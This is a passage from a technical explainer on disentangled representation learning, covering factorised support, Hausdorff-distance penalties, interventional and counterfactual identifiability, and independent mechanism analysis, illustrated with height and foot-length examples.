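The theorem covers only finite sets, though Garrabrant conjectures that it extends to a finite number of factors with infinitely many values. For height and foot length, we can calculate what happens directly. The table gives the covariances in the original population and two new ones, using the same coordinate formulas for all three. In one new population, height affects foot length and the variance of e₁ has halved. In the other, growth affects both height and foot length, and the variance of g has halved.

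| Pair of coordinates | Original population | Variance of e₁ halved | Variance of g halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height and relative foot length | 0 | 0 | −0.13 |
| Foot length and relative height | 0 | −0.24 | −0.13 |
| Size and proportion | 0 | −0.09 | 0 |
| Height and foot length | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

We can therefore use a second population to distinguish between pairs that looked equally good in the first, even with Gaussian data. This is the best evidence for the defence. Independence that persists when a cause's distribution changes is evidence of how the data arose, unlike independence in a single population. This works here because the cause's distribution changes while the equations stay the same, as the principle of independent mechanisms would suggest.

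However, the pair that survives depends on which cause changed, and it is not height and foot length in either case. In the growth model, size and proportion would survive only until the variance of n₁ or n₂ changed on its own. The stricter test removes some accidental solutions, but in all three populations it also rejects the factors we wanted.

Garrabrant suggests using independence to decide which concepts are more fundamental. Suppose a symbol is 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green. We could define "bleen" to cover blue 0s and green 1s, and describe each symbol by its number and whether it is bleen. In Garrabrant's theory, colour and number are primitive and bleen is derived. This seems right, and biased data could support it. But if height affects foot length as in the first model, the same reasoning makes relative foot length primitive and foot length derived, although foot length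 is the factor we wanted.

### Why correlated factors need an extra basic factor

Suppose half of adults are tall, and 80% of tall adults and 30% of short ones have long feet (the figures are invented). With only four outcomes, we can try each of the four factorisations. "Match" means being tall with long feet or short with short feet.

- Tall and long feet: both hold for 40% of people, but independence would require 27.5%.
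- Tall and match: both hold for 40%, but independence would require 37.5%.
- Long feet and match: both hold for 40%, but independence would require 41.25%.
- A single question with four answers fits any data, but height and foot length then have the same history, so it does not separate them.

Garrabrant allows for this by letting the observed outcomes come from a larger factored set. Garrabrant and colleagues give a general method for constructing one from a causal graph, with a basic factor for each variable and each combination of values that its direct causes can take. If height comes first, the basic factors are:

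1. Is this person tall? (50% yes)
2. Would they have long feet if they were tall? (80% yes)
3. Would they have long feet if they were short? (30% yes)

The three answers are independent, and their eight combinations produce the four observed outcomes. Shah gives the same construction for rain and a wet pavement. A third factor is needed because two independent yes-or-no questions have only two adjustable probabilities, while a distribution over four outcomes has three. The theatre company needs five basic factors, one for the food and two for each actor.

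The history of being tall contains only the first question, but the history of having long feet contains all three. The histories overlap, so the two variables are not structurally independent. Correlated variables never are, because structurally independent variables are uncorrelated in every distribution that the theory allows. We therefore cannot use the theory to determine whether two correlated factors can be changed separately.

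Shah explains that the basic factors have to be independent so that we can imagine changing one while leaving the others alone. But changing a basic factor is not the same as changing height alone. For example, suppose a short person has short feet but would have long feet if they were tall. Changing the basic factor that determines their height would also give them long feet, whereas leg surgery would make them taller without changing their feet.

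We could also begin with foot length. The basic factors would then be whether someone has long feet (55% yes), whether they would be tall with long feet (73%), and whether they would be tall without them (22%). These three are also independent and produce the same population. So more than one set of independent factors can account for the correlation, and we had to specify height and foot length before we could construct either set.

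## What data reveal factors that can be changed separately?

A surgeon can change someone's height without changing their feet, but a program that learns from photographs usually sees people only as they are. Causal separation is a claim about interventions, so the program can't check it directly. It can check which combinations of height and foot length occur. If someone could set the two separately, we might expect every combination to turn up somewhere, however rarely. In other words, we might expect the support to be factorised:

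supp(z₁, z₂) = supp(z₁) × supp(z₂).

The right-hand side contains every pairing of a possible z₁ with a possible z₂. The table applies this requirement to an invented population in which height and foot length are strongly correlated, and to the swimming club from earlier, which admits anyone who is tall or has long feet.

| | Population: long feet | Population: short feet | Club: long feet | Club: short feet |
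|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tall | 45% | 5% | 33% | 33% |
| Short | 5% | 45% | 33% | 0% |

The correlation is stronger in the population (0.8) than in the club (−0.5). But only the population has factorised support, because it includes all four combinations of height and foot length, while the club has no short members with short feet.

Independent variables always have factorised support, since the product of two positive probabilities is positive. But factorised support is a weaker requirement than independence, because correlated variables can also meet it, such as the coordinates for height and foot length in the population.

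Observational data can exclude some wrong coordinates. Suppose that height and foot length each have an upper and a lower limit, and that every combination within those limits occurs. If we plot people by height and foot length, they fill a rectangle, though perhaps very unevenly. If we plot them by size and proportion, they fill a diamond, because the range of possible proportions depends on size. Wang and Jordan (2024) make the same point in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, using the sum and difference of two bounded variables.

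This is much like the argument for evenly spread sources in ICA, except that the rectangle need not be evenly filled. But the limits are essential. The Gaussian population from earlier has none, so its support is the whole plane, and so is the support of size and proportion.

### From separate causes to every combination

Wang and Jordan derived factorised support from a causal definition. They began with the process that Suter and colleagues described, in which factors can share causes but do not affect one another. They then assumed *positivity*, which means that each factor can take any of its possible values whatever the values of the shared causes.

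Suppose that half of all people carry a gene variant. Carriers have a 95% chance of being tall and, independently, a 95% chance of having long feet. For everyone else both chances are 5%. This produces the population in the table, to the nearest percentage point. Writing c for carrier status, h for height and f for foot length, we can compare the foot lengths that are possible after an intervention on height with those that are possible among people who happen to have that height:

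p(f | do(h)) = Σ p(f | c) p(c)

p(f | h) = Σ p(f | c) p(c | h),

where both sums run over the values of c. The formulas differ only in the weight they give to carriers and non-carriers. Learning that someone is tall raises the probability that they are a carrier from 50% to 95%, but not to 100%. Neither weight falls to zero, so the same foot lengths are possible in both cases. Since setting someone's height does not affect their feet, the foot lengths possible after the intervention are simply all the foot lengths that occur. Every height must therefore occur with every foot length.

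Positivity would fail if all carriers were tall and all non-carriers had short feet. Nobody would then be short with long feet, although a surgeon could still change either measurement. Wang and Jordan say that positivity is plausible when the shared cause is coarse, such as people's preferences, and doubtful when it is detailed genetic information, which may rule out some skin colours.

An empty cell may therefore mean that the coordinates are entangled or that one factor limits another, but it may also come from a failure of positivity or from selection, as in the swimming club. A photographer could put a rabbit on a boat, so "the animal is a rabbit" and "the background is the sea" would pass Woodward's test of independent fixability, although Wang and Jordan treat them as entangled because rabbits are not found swimming in the sea.

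A full table doesn't prove separation either, because the converse of the theorem is false. In the earlier model, height affects foot length, but the Gaussian noise still makes every combination of the two possible.

### A square that keeps its shape

Wang and Jordan's first version, a 2021 preprint, contained a much stronger theorem. They claimed that, among all codes that have bounded support and carry the same information about the data, the code with factorised support is unique up to reordering the coordinates and transforming each one separately. If that were true, a program could find correlated factors from unlabelled pictures with almost no assumptions about the generator.

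Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning*, gave a counterexample. Take two factors spread evenly over a square from −1 to 1, and draw a circle of radius c inside it. Leave every point outside the circle where it is. Rotate each point inside the circle about the centre, through an angle

a(r − c),

where r is the point's distance from the centre and a is any number except zero. Points on the circle do not move, so the transformation has no tears, and it can be undone by rotating each point back. The result is a swirl inside an unchanged square.

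With the plotted values, a = 3.6 and c = 0.9, the point (0.5, 0) rotates by about 83 degrees and lands near (0.07, −0.50). A difference in the first factor has become a difference in the second coordinate. The new coordinates still fill the square, so they meet every condition of the theorem, but they mix the factors.

We could have expected something like this from earlier results. Independent coordinates always have factorised support, so any false solution that meets the independence criterion also meets this weaker one. Darmois's construction gives such a solution, since its percentiles fill a square even when the original factors are correlated.

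Wang and Jordan revised the preprint in February 2022, adding an assumption about how two competing codes could be related. Ghosh and colleagues replied that it was unclear what the assumption meant for the process that generates the data, or whether anyone could test it. The 2024 version states that factorised support alone is usually insufficient. The theorem from the previous section, which lets us reject some codes, still holds, as does a uniqueness result for cases where we have already recovered the factors up to a linear mixture.

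Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) proved that result in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*. They assume that the generator is a polynomial, that different factor values always give different observations, and that the program's decoder is a polynomial of the same degree. They first show that the learned coordinates can differ from the factors only by a linear mixture and a shift. With one factor z and a quadratic generator, the learned coordinate ẑ must reproduce the same observations through its own quadratic decoder, so both ẑ and ẑ² must be at most quadratic in z. If ẑ contained a z² term, ẑ² would contain a z⁴ term, so ẑ must be linear in z.

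This restriction to linear mixtures rules out the swirl. The remaining mixtures can rotate or shear a rectangle, and its sides stay parallel to the axes only if each new coordinate depends on a single factor. The factors are therefore identifiable up to order, scale and shift if they are bounded, every pair has factorised support, and the support reaches its limits in a regular way, without isolated extreme points. The factors may be correlated, so this result extends linear ICA, which requires them to be independent.

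The polynomial assumption is demanding because the theorem requires at least as many measurements per observation as the polynomial has terms, and a full cubic in ten factors has 286. Ahuja and colleagues ran tests on simulated polynomial data with 200 measurements. The learned coordinates had average correlations of 0.91 to 0.99 with the true factors when the support was factorised, and 0.59 to 0.73 when causal links between the factors made the support non-factorised.

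### Measuring the missing combinations

To use factorised support in training, a program needs to measure how far a code is from having it. Both Wang and Jordan and a second group chose the *Hausdorff distance*. Take each point in the factorised support, find the nearest point that actually occurs, and record the gap. The Hausdorff distance is the largest of these gaps:

d_H = max over r in S₁ × S₂ of [min over s in S of ‖r − s‖],

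where S is the support of the pair and S₁ and S₂ are the supports of the separate coordinates. If every combination occurs, the distance is zero. For the diamond that size and proportion fill, with each coordinate rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the largest gaps are at the corners of the square, and the distance is 0.35.

Wang and Jordan tested whether this distance could distinguish disentangled codes from entangled ones. They sampled four image datasets so that the true factors had correlations above 0.8, then compared those factors with versions distorted by random cubic polynomials. The distance ranked the true factors higher in 89% to 99.8% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. Total correlation ranked them higher in 86% of comparisons on one dataset but in only 7% to 16% on the other three. However, the distortions suited the new measure, because a random polynomial will usually bend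 the edges of a rectangle, while a swirl would have left them straight.

Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, reached the same criterion by relaxing independence, without a causal argument. They made one further relaxation. Ten factors with ten values each have ten billion combinations, which no dataset could contain, but each pair of factors has only 100. Their method therefore adds up the distances for all pairs of coordinates and minimises

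reconstruction error + γ · Σ d_H(zᵢ, zⱼ).

Without the reconstruction term, a program could reduce every distance to zero by giving all pictures the same code. Researchers can also add the penalty to an existing method such as β-VAE.

They trained more than 20,000 models on Shapes3D, dSprites and MPI3D, using the sampling formula from Träuble and colleagues to correlate one, two or three pairs of factors. In another condition, which they call a shared confounder, they correlated one factor with all the others. They evaluated the models on images without these correlations. The table gives median scores on Shapes3D, out of 100, on a measure that is higher when each coordinate helps predict only one factor.

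| Method | No correlation | One pair | Two pairs | Three pairs | Shared confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 70.7 | 71.6 | 55.6 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| Support penalty alone | 78.3 | 77.8 | 56.0 | 47.5 | 46.2 |
| β-VAE with support penalty | 91.2 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 47.9 | 63.5 |
| β-TCVAE | 77.1 | 71.1 | 63.8 | 47.3 | 49.9 |
| β-TCVAE with support penalty | 85.7 | 75.2 | 68.3 | 51.6 | 61.5 |

Roth and colleagues report relative improvements of "over +60%". That figure comes from the shared-confounder condition on Shapes3D, where adding the penalty to β-VAE raised the score by 67%, from 38.0 to 63.5. The other gains over β-VAE on Shapes3D were only 13% to 29%. Some relative gains on dSprites are larger, but they start from very low scores. For example, β-TCVAE's score with two correlated pairs rose from 11.4 to 27.8. No method scored above 33 on MPI3D in any condition.

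The distance might also help users choose between trained models without using labels. Across models, a smaller distance on the training data tended to go with better disentanglement on the test data, although the relationship weakened as the training correlations grew. Locatello and colleagues had found no such consistent relationship for total correlation.

The penalty may have worked for a different reason from the one its designers gave. Under the sampling formula with a shared confounder, an image that combines the lowest value of one correlated factor with the highest value of the other is about 270,000 times rarer than an image in which they match. The ratio is far more extreme for the correlated pairs. The models can therefore have seen hardly any of the combinations that the argument for factorised support depends on. The penalty also raised β-VAE's score by 29% when there was no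 correlation, so some of the benefit probably comes from another effect on training.

### When the corners are empty in practice

A distribution's support includes rare combinations of factors, but samples come mostly from high-density regions. If a combination of two factors occurs once in a thousand cases, a sample of a thousand will miss it 37% of the time, and a training batch of 64 will miss it 94% of the time. When a combination is missing from the data, the program can't determine whether it is rare or impossible.

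The problem is much worse for strongly correlated continuous factors. In the invented population where height and foot length have a correlation of 0.8, fewer than one person in seven billion would be at least 190 cm tall with feet no longer than 22 cm, even though each measurement is only two standard deviations from its average.

A sample from this population fills a slanted ellipse and leaves two corners of the chart empty. If we keep only the densest 99% of the population and rescale each coordinate to run from 0 to 1, the Hausdorff distance for height and foot length is 0.48. Size and proportion, treated the same way, fill a circle, and their distance is 0.21. So a program that estimates support from the bulk of the data will select size and proportion, as it would if it used total correlation.

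A larger sample helps only if it includes combinations of extreme values. It also brings in outliers, and a single one can stretch a coordinate's range and leave a large gap in the observed combinations. Wang and Jordan suggest replacing the largest and smallest values with less extreme quantiles. This makes the estimate more stable, but it may discard the unusual people who showed that a combination was possible.

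### Interventions that fill the gaps

An experimenter can create rare combinations of factors instead of waiting for them. Ahuja and colleagues describe pictures of two balls in a box, where the first ball's position limits where the second can be, so some combinations of positions never appear in passively collected data. If someone sets the second ball's position without regard to the first, it can be anywhere in the box, and its support (the set of positions it can take) no longer depends on where the first ball is.

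The intervention need not remove all of the first ball's influence. The second ball may still tend to be near the first, as long as its range of possible positions is the same wherever the first ball is. In general, such an intervention stops a factor's support, the range of values it can take, from depending on the values of its causes. The factor's own effects may still depend on it.

Ahuja and colleagues proved that this pattern limits how far the learned coordinates can mix the factors. They again assume an invertible polynomial generator, so only linear mixtures remain. The program searches for a coordinate whose support is independent of the others in the interventional data. If the intervened factor's support is independent of all the others, the program can recover that factor exactly, apart from its scale and offset. If it is independent of only some, the program separates the factors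 partially, into groups.

The strongest result is for interventions that hold a factor at one value. Suppose surgeons bring a group of patients to exactly 180 cm, and the program knows which pictures show these patients. It need not know that height was the factor or that 180 cm was the value. It looks for a coordinate that is constant across the group. After the first step, any coordinate has the form

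ẑ = e · height + a · foot length + b.

Height is constant in this group and foot length is not, so ẑ can be constant only if a = 0. ẑ therefore measures only height. A second experiment that fixed foot length would identify the other factor. The argument requires the remaining factors to vary freely enough within each group, but it needs no assumption about their correlations or causal links.

The theorem also covers data that have been filtered without any intervention. Ahuja and colleagues give the example of selecting images with the same background colour. The method can identify the factor because some quantity is known to be constant within a group of images. If an experimenter held the sum of height and foot length constant instead, the same method would return the sum. The experimenter's choice of what to hold fixed therefore partly determines which variables to use.

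On simulated polynomial data, one experiment per factor raised the average correlation with the true factors from 0.60–0.80 to at least 0.95. Recovering the factors from pictures of the two balls was harder, because drawing a ball is not a polynomial operation. For non-polynomial generators, the theory guarantees only approximate recovery, and only with many experiments that fix the same factor at different values. With one experiment for each of the four ball coordinates, the average correlations were between 0.33 and 0.43. With five per coordinate, or 20 in total, they were between 0.77 and 0.88, and going from seven to nine per coordinate did not improve them further.

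### The same object seen twice

An experiment on height gives two collections of pictures, one of ordinary people and one of surgery patients, but it does not show what any particular patient looked like before surgery. Pairs of pictures of the same person before and after surgery do, and Ahuja and colleagues note that such pairs carry much more information than the two collections alone. In causal theory, these pairs are called counterfactual data because they show what the same person looks like when one thing is different.

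Träuble and colleagues used pairs like these to separate correlated factors, as described earlier. Pairs also rule out solutions that the factors' support can't. In the swirled square, the factor values (0.5, 0) become (0.07, −0.50), while (0.9, 0) stays where it is. These two points differ only in the first factor but in both swirled coordinates, so a program that requires only one coordinate to change can reject the swirl. It can also reject Darmois's coordinates, but only if it has pairs in which height changes. A change in height alone also alters a person's foot-length percentile among people of their height, whereas a change in foot length alone alters only that percentile.

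The generator need not be a polynomial if the data come in counterfactual pairs. Ahuja and colleagues list a 2022 result by Brehmer showing that factors can be identified from such data when the generator is smooth and has a smooth inverse. Brehmer's result also requires each factor to be an invertible function of its noise term once its causes are fixed.

The factors a program can learn from pairs depend on how the pairs differ. Cutting a flagpole in half on a sunny day changes its height and the length of its shadow, but not the sun's angle. If the sun moves, its angle and the shadow change, but the pole's height doesn't. A program that looks for one change per pair would learn the pole's height and the sun's angle, and would treat the shadow as a result of both. That describes the physics well, but an animator who wanted to control the shadow directly would need pairs in which only the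 shadow changed.

Pairs of observations that differ in only a few factors are hard to collect outside a laboratory or simulator. Consecutive video frames can sometimes be used instead, if only a few factors change between them. Two photographs of different people are usually unsuitable because the people will differ in many ways.

### What a few interventions can add

A program may make poor use of interventional data. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, trained a network to predict two binary factors, A and B, from points arranged in the shape of a windmill. A determined which blade a point was on, and B determined its distance from the centre. B always equalled A in the passive data, but a fair coin set B under intervention. The training set had 40,000 examples, of which 400 were interventional.

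The network predicted A correctly for 99.97% of new passive examples but only 58.56% of interventional ones. Always guessing 1 would have done about as well, since A was 1 in 60% of cases. The curved blades made A hard to read from the points, so the network had used B as a shortcut. Giving the interventional examples as much weight as the passive ones raised interventional accuracy to 68.65% and lowered passive accuracy to 93.24%.

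Sreekumar and Boddeti found that the network's codes for A and B remained dependent in the interventional data, where the factors themselves were independent. They proposed penalizing this dependence during training, but only on the interventional examples. In their tests on facial attributes and toxic text, the penalty made predictions more robust to interventions than ordinary training did. Requiring independence is reasonable for these examples because an experimenter has already broken the link between the factors. The method needs labels and some knowledge of which factor causes which, so it improves codes for known factors but doesn't discover new ones.

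*Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026) shows that some correlated factors can be found without interventions. Each factor takes a few distinct values, such as whether a student has mastered a skill. Each measurement depends on only some of the factors, as an exam question may require two skills out of ten, and the measurements are independent of one another given the factors. Under further mild conditions, data collected without interventions determine the factors up to their labels, except at special parameter values that have probability zero.

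The skills can be correlated, and one can cause another, so the result is an important exception to the pessimism about passive data. But it depends on the sparse pattern of measurements. An exam designer can often say which skills a question tests, but it is harder to say which pixels depend on a person's height, since in most photographs making the person taller changes a great many of them. The procedure for recovering causal links also does not determine the direction of some links.

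### Identified factors and false predictions

Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, argue that recovering the right factors and the right causal graph does not guarantee that the resulting model will correctly predict what happens when someone intervenes on a factor. Their reason is that a model describes interventions while people perform actions, so predicting the effect of an action also requires a way to match actions to interventions.

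Their example has two unnamed variables, which we can treat as height and foot length in standard units. Suppose height affects foot length and the two have a correlation of 0.5. The table gives the results of three actions, none of which changes the variance of either measurement.

| Action | Average height | Average foot length | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
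| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The first action behaves like an intervention on height, and foot length responds as usual. The second behaves like an intervention on foot length that cuts its link to height. If the generator is linear, passive data and data from these two actions are enough to identify both factors, up to order and scale, and the causal arrow between them.

The model then predicts that raising the average height by 1 will raise the average foot length by 0.5. The third action raises the average height by 1, but it also raises the average foot length by 1. If that action counts as an intervention on height, the prediction is false, even though the program identified everything correctly.

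The third action may well have changed more than height, like the growth hormone from earlier, which lengthens the feet directly. But we need some reason to think so besides the failed prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that if an action counts as an intervention only when its results match the model, then every model that fits the passive data passes every test, including a model in which foot length affects height. They also proved that four plausible rules for matching actions with interventions together lead to this circular position. One of the rules is that an action that behaves like an intervention is that intervention. Another is that no action counts as two interventions with different effects.

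Total cholesterol causes the same difficulty. In one version of the example, a model that contains only total cholesterol and a heart disease score fits the passive data perfectly. It predicts that the score will rise by 0.5 for each unit of total cholesterol, but raising LDL alone by one unit raises the score by 2.

So we need an assumption about all the actions to which we will apply the model, as well as those that produced the training data. It would be enough if every possible action changed the mechanism behind only one of the two variables. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that the model's predictions then hold for any action that we interpret as an intervention on a single variable. The hormone violates this assumption, and for most learned factors it would be hard to rule out every action like it.

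Alternatively, we could decide in advance which actions count. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest counting only the simplest action that produces a given change, judging simplicity by a standard outside the model. In a study of how smoking affects the heart, for example, participants who took up smoking and exercise together would not count. For height, we might count operations on the leg bones but not drugs that act on the whole body. The model could then fail a test, because a surgeon might operate on the legs and find that the feet did not change as predicted.

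## What does it mean for factors to have orthogonal effects?

To apply a causal test, we have to decide which actions count as changing one factor alone. Simon and colleagues avoid that decision by defining disentanglement in terms of the observations themselves. Under their definition, factors are disentangled if small changes in different factors move the observations in perpendicular directions.

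### A red object on a red background

Suppose a picture has five pixels, one showing an object and four showing the background, and each pixel records only how red it is. Let a be the redness of the object and b the redness of the background. The generator is

f(a, b) = (a, b, b, b, b),

and the two columns of its Jacobian are

∂f/∂a = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0)

∂f/∂b = (0, 1, 1, 1, 1).

To find their inner product, we multiply matching entries and add the results. Every product includes a zero, so the total is zero and the effects are orthogonal.

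Now suppose the photographer likes matching colours, so a and b have a correlation of 0.9. The generator and its columns stay the same, so the inner product is still zero.

Other coordinates for the same pictures can fail the test. Let u = (a + b)/√2 be overall redness and v = (a − b)/√2 the mismatch between object and background. Their columns are (1, 1, 1, 1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1, −1, −1, −1)/√2, whose inner product is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. If a and b are Gaussian with equal variances, u and v are independent, like size and proportion in the earlier example. Someone looking for independent coordinates would therefore choose u and v, while someone looking for orthogonal effects would choose a and b.

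But orthogonality also holds for other coordinates, such as a + 2b and a − 2b. Their columns are perpendicular because doubling b makes up for the background's larger area. The next section covers the further conditions needed to exclude such pairs.

Causally separate factors can also fail the test. Someone could repaint the object and the background separately, but if the background reflects some red light onto the object, the first pixel might be a + 0.5b. The second column is then (0.5, 1, 1, 1, 1), and its inner product with the first column is 0.5.

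### Independent mechanism analysis

Gresele and colleagues developed this idea in 2021 under the name *independent mechanism analysis* (IMA). They began with the problem of separating voices recorded by several microphones. The principle of independent causal mechanisms implies that the way a room carries sound should not be tuned to what people say in it. They extended this principle to each speaker's separate influence on the recording, since people at a party do not usually coordinate where they stand to produce a particular pattern at the microphones.

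Gresele and colleagues compared the causes' effects with one another because an existing test was too easy to pass. That test looks for a relationship between the distribution of the causes and how strongly the mechanism stretches different regions. Evenly spread causes always pass, because their distribution has no pattern for the mechanism to match. Darmois's construction turns any continuous data into evenly spread quantiles, so its false solutions pass too.

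Untuned effects should be close to perpendicular because random directions in a space with many dimensions usually are. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in n dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√n. With three measurements this is 0.58, so almost any angle is possible. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 measurements, and about 95% of pairs of random directions would be within roughly one degree of a right angle.

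*Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this for several factors at once. If each factor's direction of influence is drawn independently, with all directions equally likely, the chance of a substantial departure from orthogonality falls exponentially as the number of measurements grows. The paper extends the result to nonlinear generators built from many small linear pieces.

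The directions of real factors are not drawn this way, however. Suppose a camera photographs a wall lit by two lamps. Each lamp can only add light, so no entry in either column is negative, and the inner product is positive if any pixel receives light from both. The lamps' effects are then not orthogonal, even though the lamps have separate switches, and adding pixels to the camera doesn't change this. Gresele and colleagues give a similar example for sound: architects design concert halls so that listeners hear much the same thing wherever a singer stands on the stage, which makes the singers' columns more nearly parallel.

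### Measuring the departure from a right angle

Gresele and colleagues measure the departure from orthogonality with a quantity called the *local IMA contrast*. At a point s in the space of factor values, it is

c(f, s) = Σᵢ log ‖∂f/∂sᵢ‖ − log |J|.

The first term is the sum of the logarithms of the column lengths. In the second, |J| is the volume of the slanted box whose edges are the columns. With two factors, this is the area of a parallelogram.

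The area of a parallelogram is the product of its side lengths and the sine of the angle θ between them. The lengths therefore cancel, which leaves

c = −log(sin θ).

For two columns of length 1 at 60 degrees to each other, the logarithms of the lengths sum to log 1 + log 1 = 0. The parallelogram they span has area sin 60° ≈ 0.866, and the natural logarithm of that area is about −0.144. The contrast is therefore 0 − (−0.144), or about 0.14.

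| Angle between the columns | Area, if both have length 1 | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1 | 0 |
| 80° | 0.985 | 0.015 |
| 60° | 0.866 | 0.144 |
| 30° | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 10° | 0.174 | 1.751 |

With more factors, we can build the volume one column at a time. Each new column multiplies the volume by its height above the space that the earlier columns span. This height is at most the column's length, and equals it only if the column is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The volume therefore equals the product of the lengths when all the columns are perpendicular, and is smaller otherwise. This is Hadamard's inequality, and it means that the contrast is zero when the columns are perpendicular and positive otherwise.

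Pictures usually have many more pixels than factors, so J is not square and has no determinant. Ghosh and colleagues replace log |J| with ½ log det(JᵀJ), which measures the same volume. For a and b in the five-pixel picture, JᵀJ has 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the second term is ½ log 4 = log 2. The columns have lengths 1 and 2, so the first term is also log 2 and the contrast is zero. For overall redness and mismatch, the contrast is 0.22.

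The contrast doesn't depend on the units of the factors. If we measure b in units half as large, its column halves in length, and the volume halves too. The contrast also stays the same if we stretch each factor nonlinearly. This is convenient because a disentangled representation need only match the factors up to such changes.

### False solutions that the contrast rules out

Gresele and colleagues proved that Darmois's construction has a positive contrast whenever at least two of the observed variables are dependent. In this construction, the first observed variable depends only on the first coordinate, the second on the first two, and so on, so the Jacobian is triangular. A triangular matrix can have perpendicular columns only if everything off its diagonal is zero. Each observed variable would then depend only on its own coordinate, and because the coordinates are independent, the observed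 variables would be independent too, contrary to the assumption.

We can check this with height and foot length. Suppose we observe both directly in standard units, with a correlation of 0.8. Up to rescaling, the Darmois coordinates that start from height satisfy

height = y₁

foot length = 0.8y₁ + 0.6y₂.

The columns are (1, 0.8) and (0, 0.6), and the contrast is 0.25. If the coordinates are height and foot length themselves, the columns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the contrast is zero. So the contrast is lower for the intended factors, even though they are correlated. But size and proportion also have a contrast of zero, since their columns are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2.

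In a second theorem, Gresele and colleagues considered the transformation that Locatello and colleagues used in their impossibility proof, which maps the factors to Gaussians, rotates them, and maps them back. They showed that if the true generator preserves angles, this transformation raises the contrast above zero, unless every factor is Gaussian or the rotation only swaps the non-Gaussian factors with others. If all the factors are Gaussian with equal variances, the transformation is an ordinary rotation, and the contrast stays at zero.

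These theorems exclude particular false solutions. Gresele and colleagues did not prove that the contrast excludes all of them, but they tested it experimentally. They generated 1,000 random angle-preserving mixtures of two independent sources, trained a network to find a Darmois solution for each, and found a contrast clearly above zero every time. With up to ten sources, the average contrast of the false solutions was generally higher. They also tried mixtures from random neural networks, whose columns are not exactly perpendicular. The true mixture's contrast rose as they added layers, but the Darmois solution's was still typically higher.

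They then used the contrast in training. Their model was a *normalising flow*, an invertible network that can compute the exact probability density of each observation. They maximised

average log-likelihood − λ · average contrast,

training 50 models for each of three values of λ with five sources, and the same again with seven. Models with λ = 0.5 or 1 recovered the sources better than models with λ = 0, and the two positive values did about equally well. The sources in these tests were independent and the true mixtures preserved angles, so the experiments show that the penalty helps when its assumptions hold.

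Galperin and Köthe (2026), in *From Core to Detail*, applied the same penalty to celebrity photographs reduced to 28 by 28 colour pixels. Computing all 2,352 columns for every picture would be too slow, so they chose one column at random for each picture and scaled up its contribution. The resulting estimate is correct on average, and training is only 2.5 times slower than for an ordinary flow.

The true factors of a photograph are unknown, so Galperin and Köthe tested whether two training runs with different random seeds found the same features. They counted a feature as stable if the average squared cosine between its directions of change in the two runs was at least 0.5. With λ = 1, a pair of runs shared 121 stable features on average. Pairs of carefully tuned VAEs shared at most 16, though each VAE had only 32 coordinates, and pairs of ordinary flows shared none. Some features were easy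 to interpret, such as head pose and the direction of gaze. When they shuffled the pixels of every picture in the same way, the flow found matching features, so it did not rely on which pixels were neighbours.

Features can be stable without matching the true factors. Principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions by design, yielded 653 shared, stable components in the same test. Where the true factors were known, the results were mixed. On one measure of disentanglement, the best flow scored higher than the best VAE on Shapes3D (0.52 against 0.42) but lower on dSprites (0.19 against 0.25). The flows also had an independent Gaussian prior, so they combined orthogonality with independence.

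### Orthogonality where the data are

The contrast described so far applies at a single point. To score a whole model, Gresele and colleagues average it over the distribution of the factors:

C(f, p) = ∫ c(f, s) p(s) ds.

High-density regions, where p(s) is large, therefore dominate the score. Suppose the columns are perpendicular for 99% of the data and 30 degrees apart for the other 1%. The average contrast is 0.01 × 0.693, or about 0.007. A model whose columns were about 7 degrees from perpendicular everywhere would have the same score.

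This weighting is reasonable for a learned generator. If the training photographs include nobody three metres tall, the network will still produce an image of such a person, but the image will depend on how the network extrapolates. We have no evidence about the correct columns there, so we have little reason to reject a model because of its columns there. Galperin and Köthe's penalty has the same effect, since they evaluate it at the training pictures.

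Because of the weighting, the score also depends on the distribution of the factors. The distribution determines how much each point counts, though not whether two columns are perpendicular there. A generator whose columns are perpendicular everywhere scores zero under any distribution, but if they are perpendicular only in some places, changing the distribution can change the score.

Strong correlation between two factors causes a further problem, because their values lie close to a line. Suppose the object's redness and the background's redness each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.99. Among pictures with the same background redness, the object's redness then has a standard deviation of only 0.14. The column for the object describes what happens when only the object's redness changes, but the data contain very little variation of that kind.

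In the extreme case the object always matches the background, so a = b. Consider a false generator that uses a for the object and one of the background pixels:

g(a, b) = (a, a, b, b, b).

Its columns, (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1, 1), are perpendicular. When a = b, it produces the same pictures as the true generator, so neither the data nor the contrast distinguishes them. The data determine only the sum of the two columns, which is how the picture changes when both factors rise together. That sum can be split into two perpendicular parts in many ways.

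At a correlation of 0.99, the false generator makes errors because it colours one background pixel to match the object. But the typical error is 0.14, compared with 1.41 for uncorrelated factors, so noise in the pixels hides it much more easily. The contrast can require perpendicular columns at every point on the ridge, but we need some variation across the ridge to check that they are the right columns.

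### Why VAEs tend towards orthogonal effects

VAEs sometimes find separate factors even though their Gaussian prior is unchanged by rotation. *Unpicking Data at the Seams* (Allen, 2024) builds on earlier work that attributes this to the encoder's diagonal covariance matrix, which was chosen for computational convenience. A diagonal matrix means that the encoder's distribution for a single picture, q(z|x), allows no correlations between errors in the latent coordinates.

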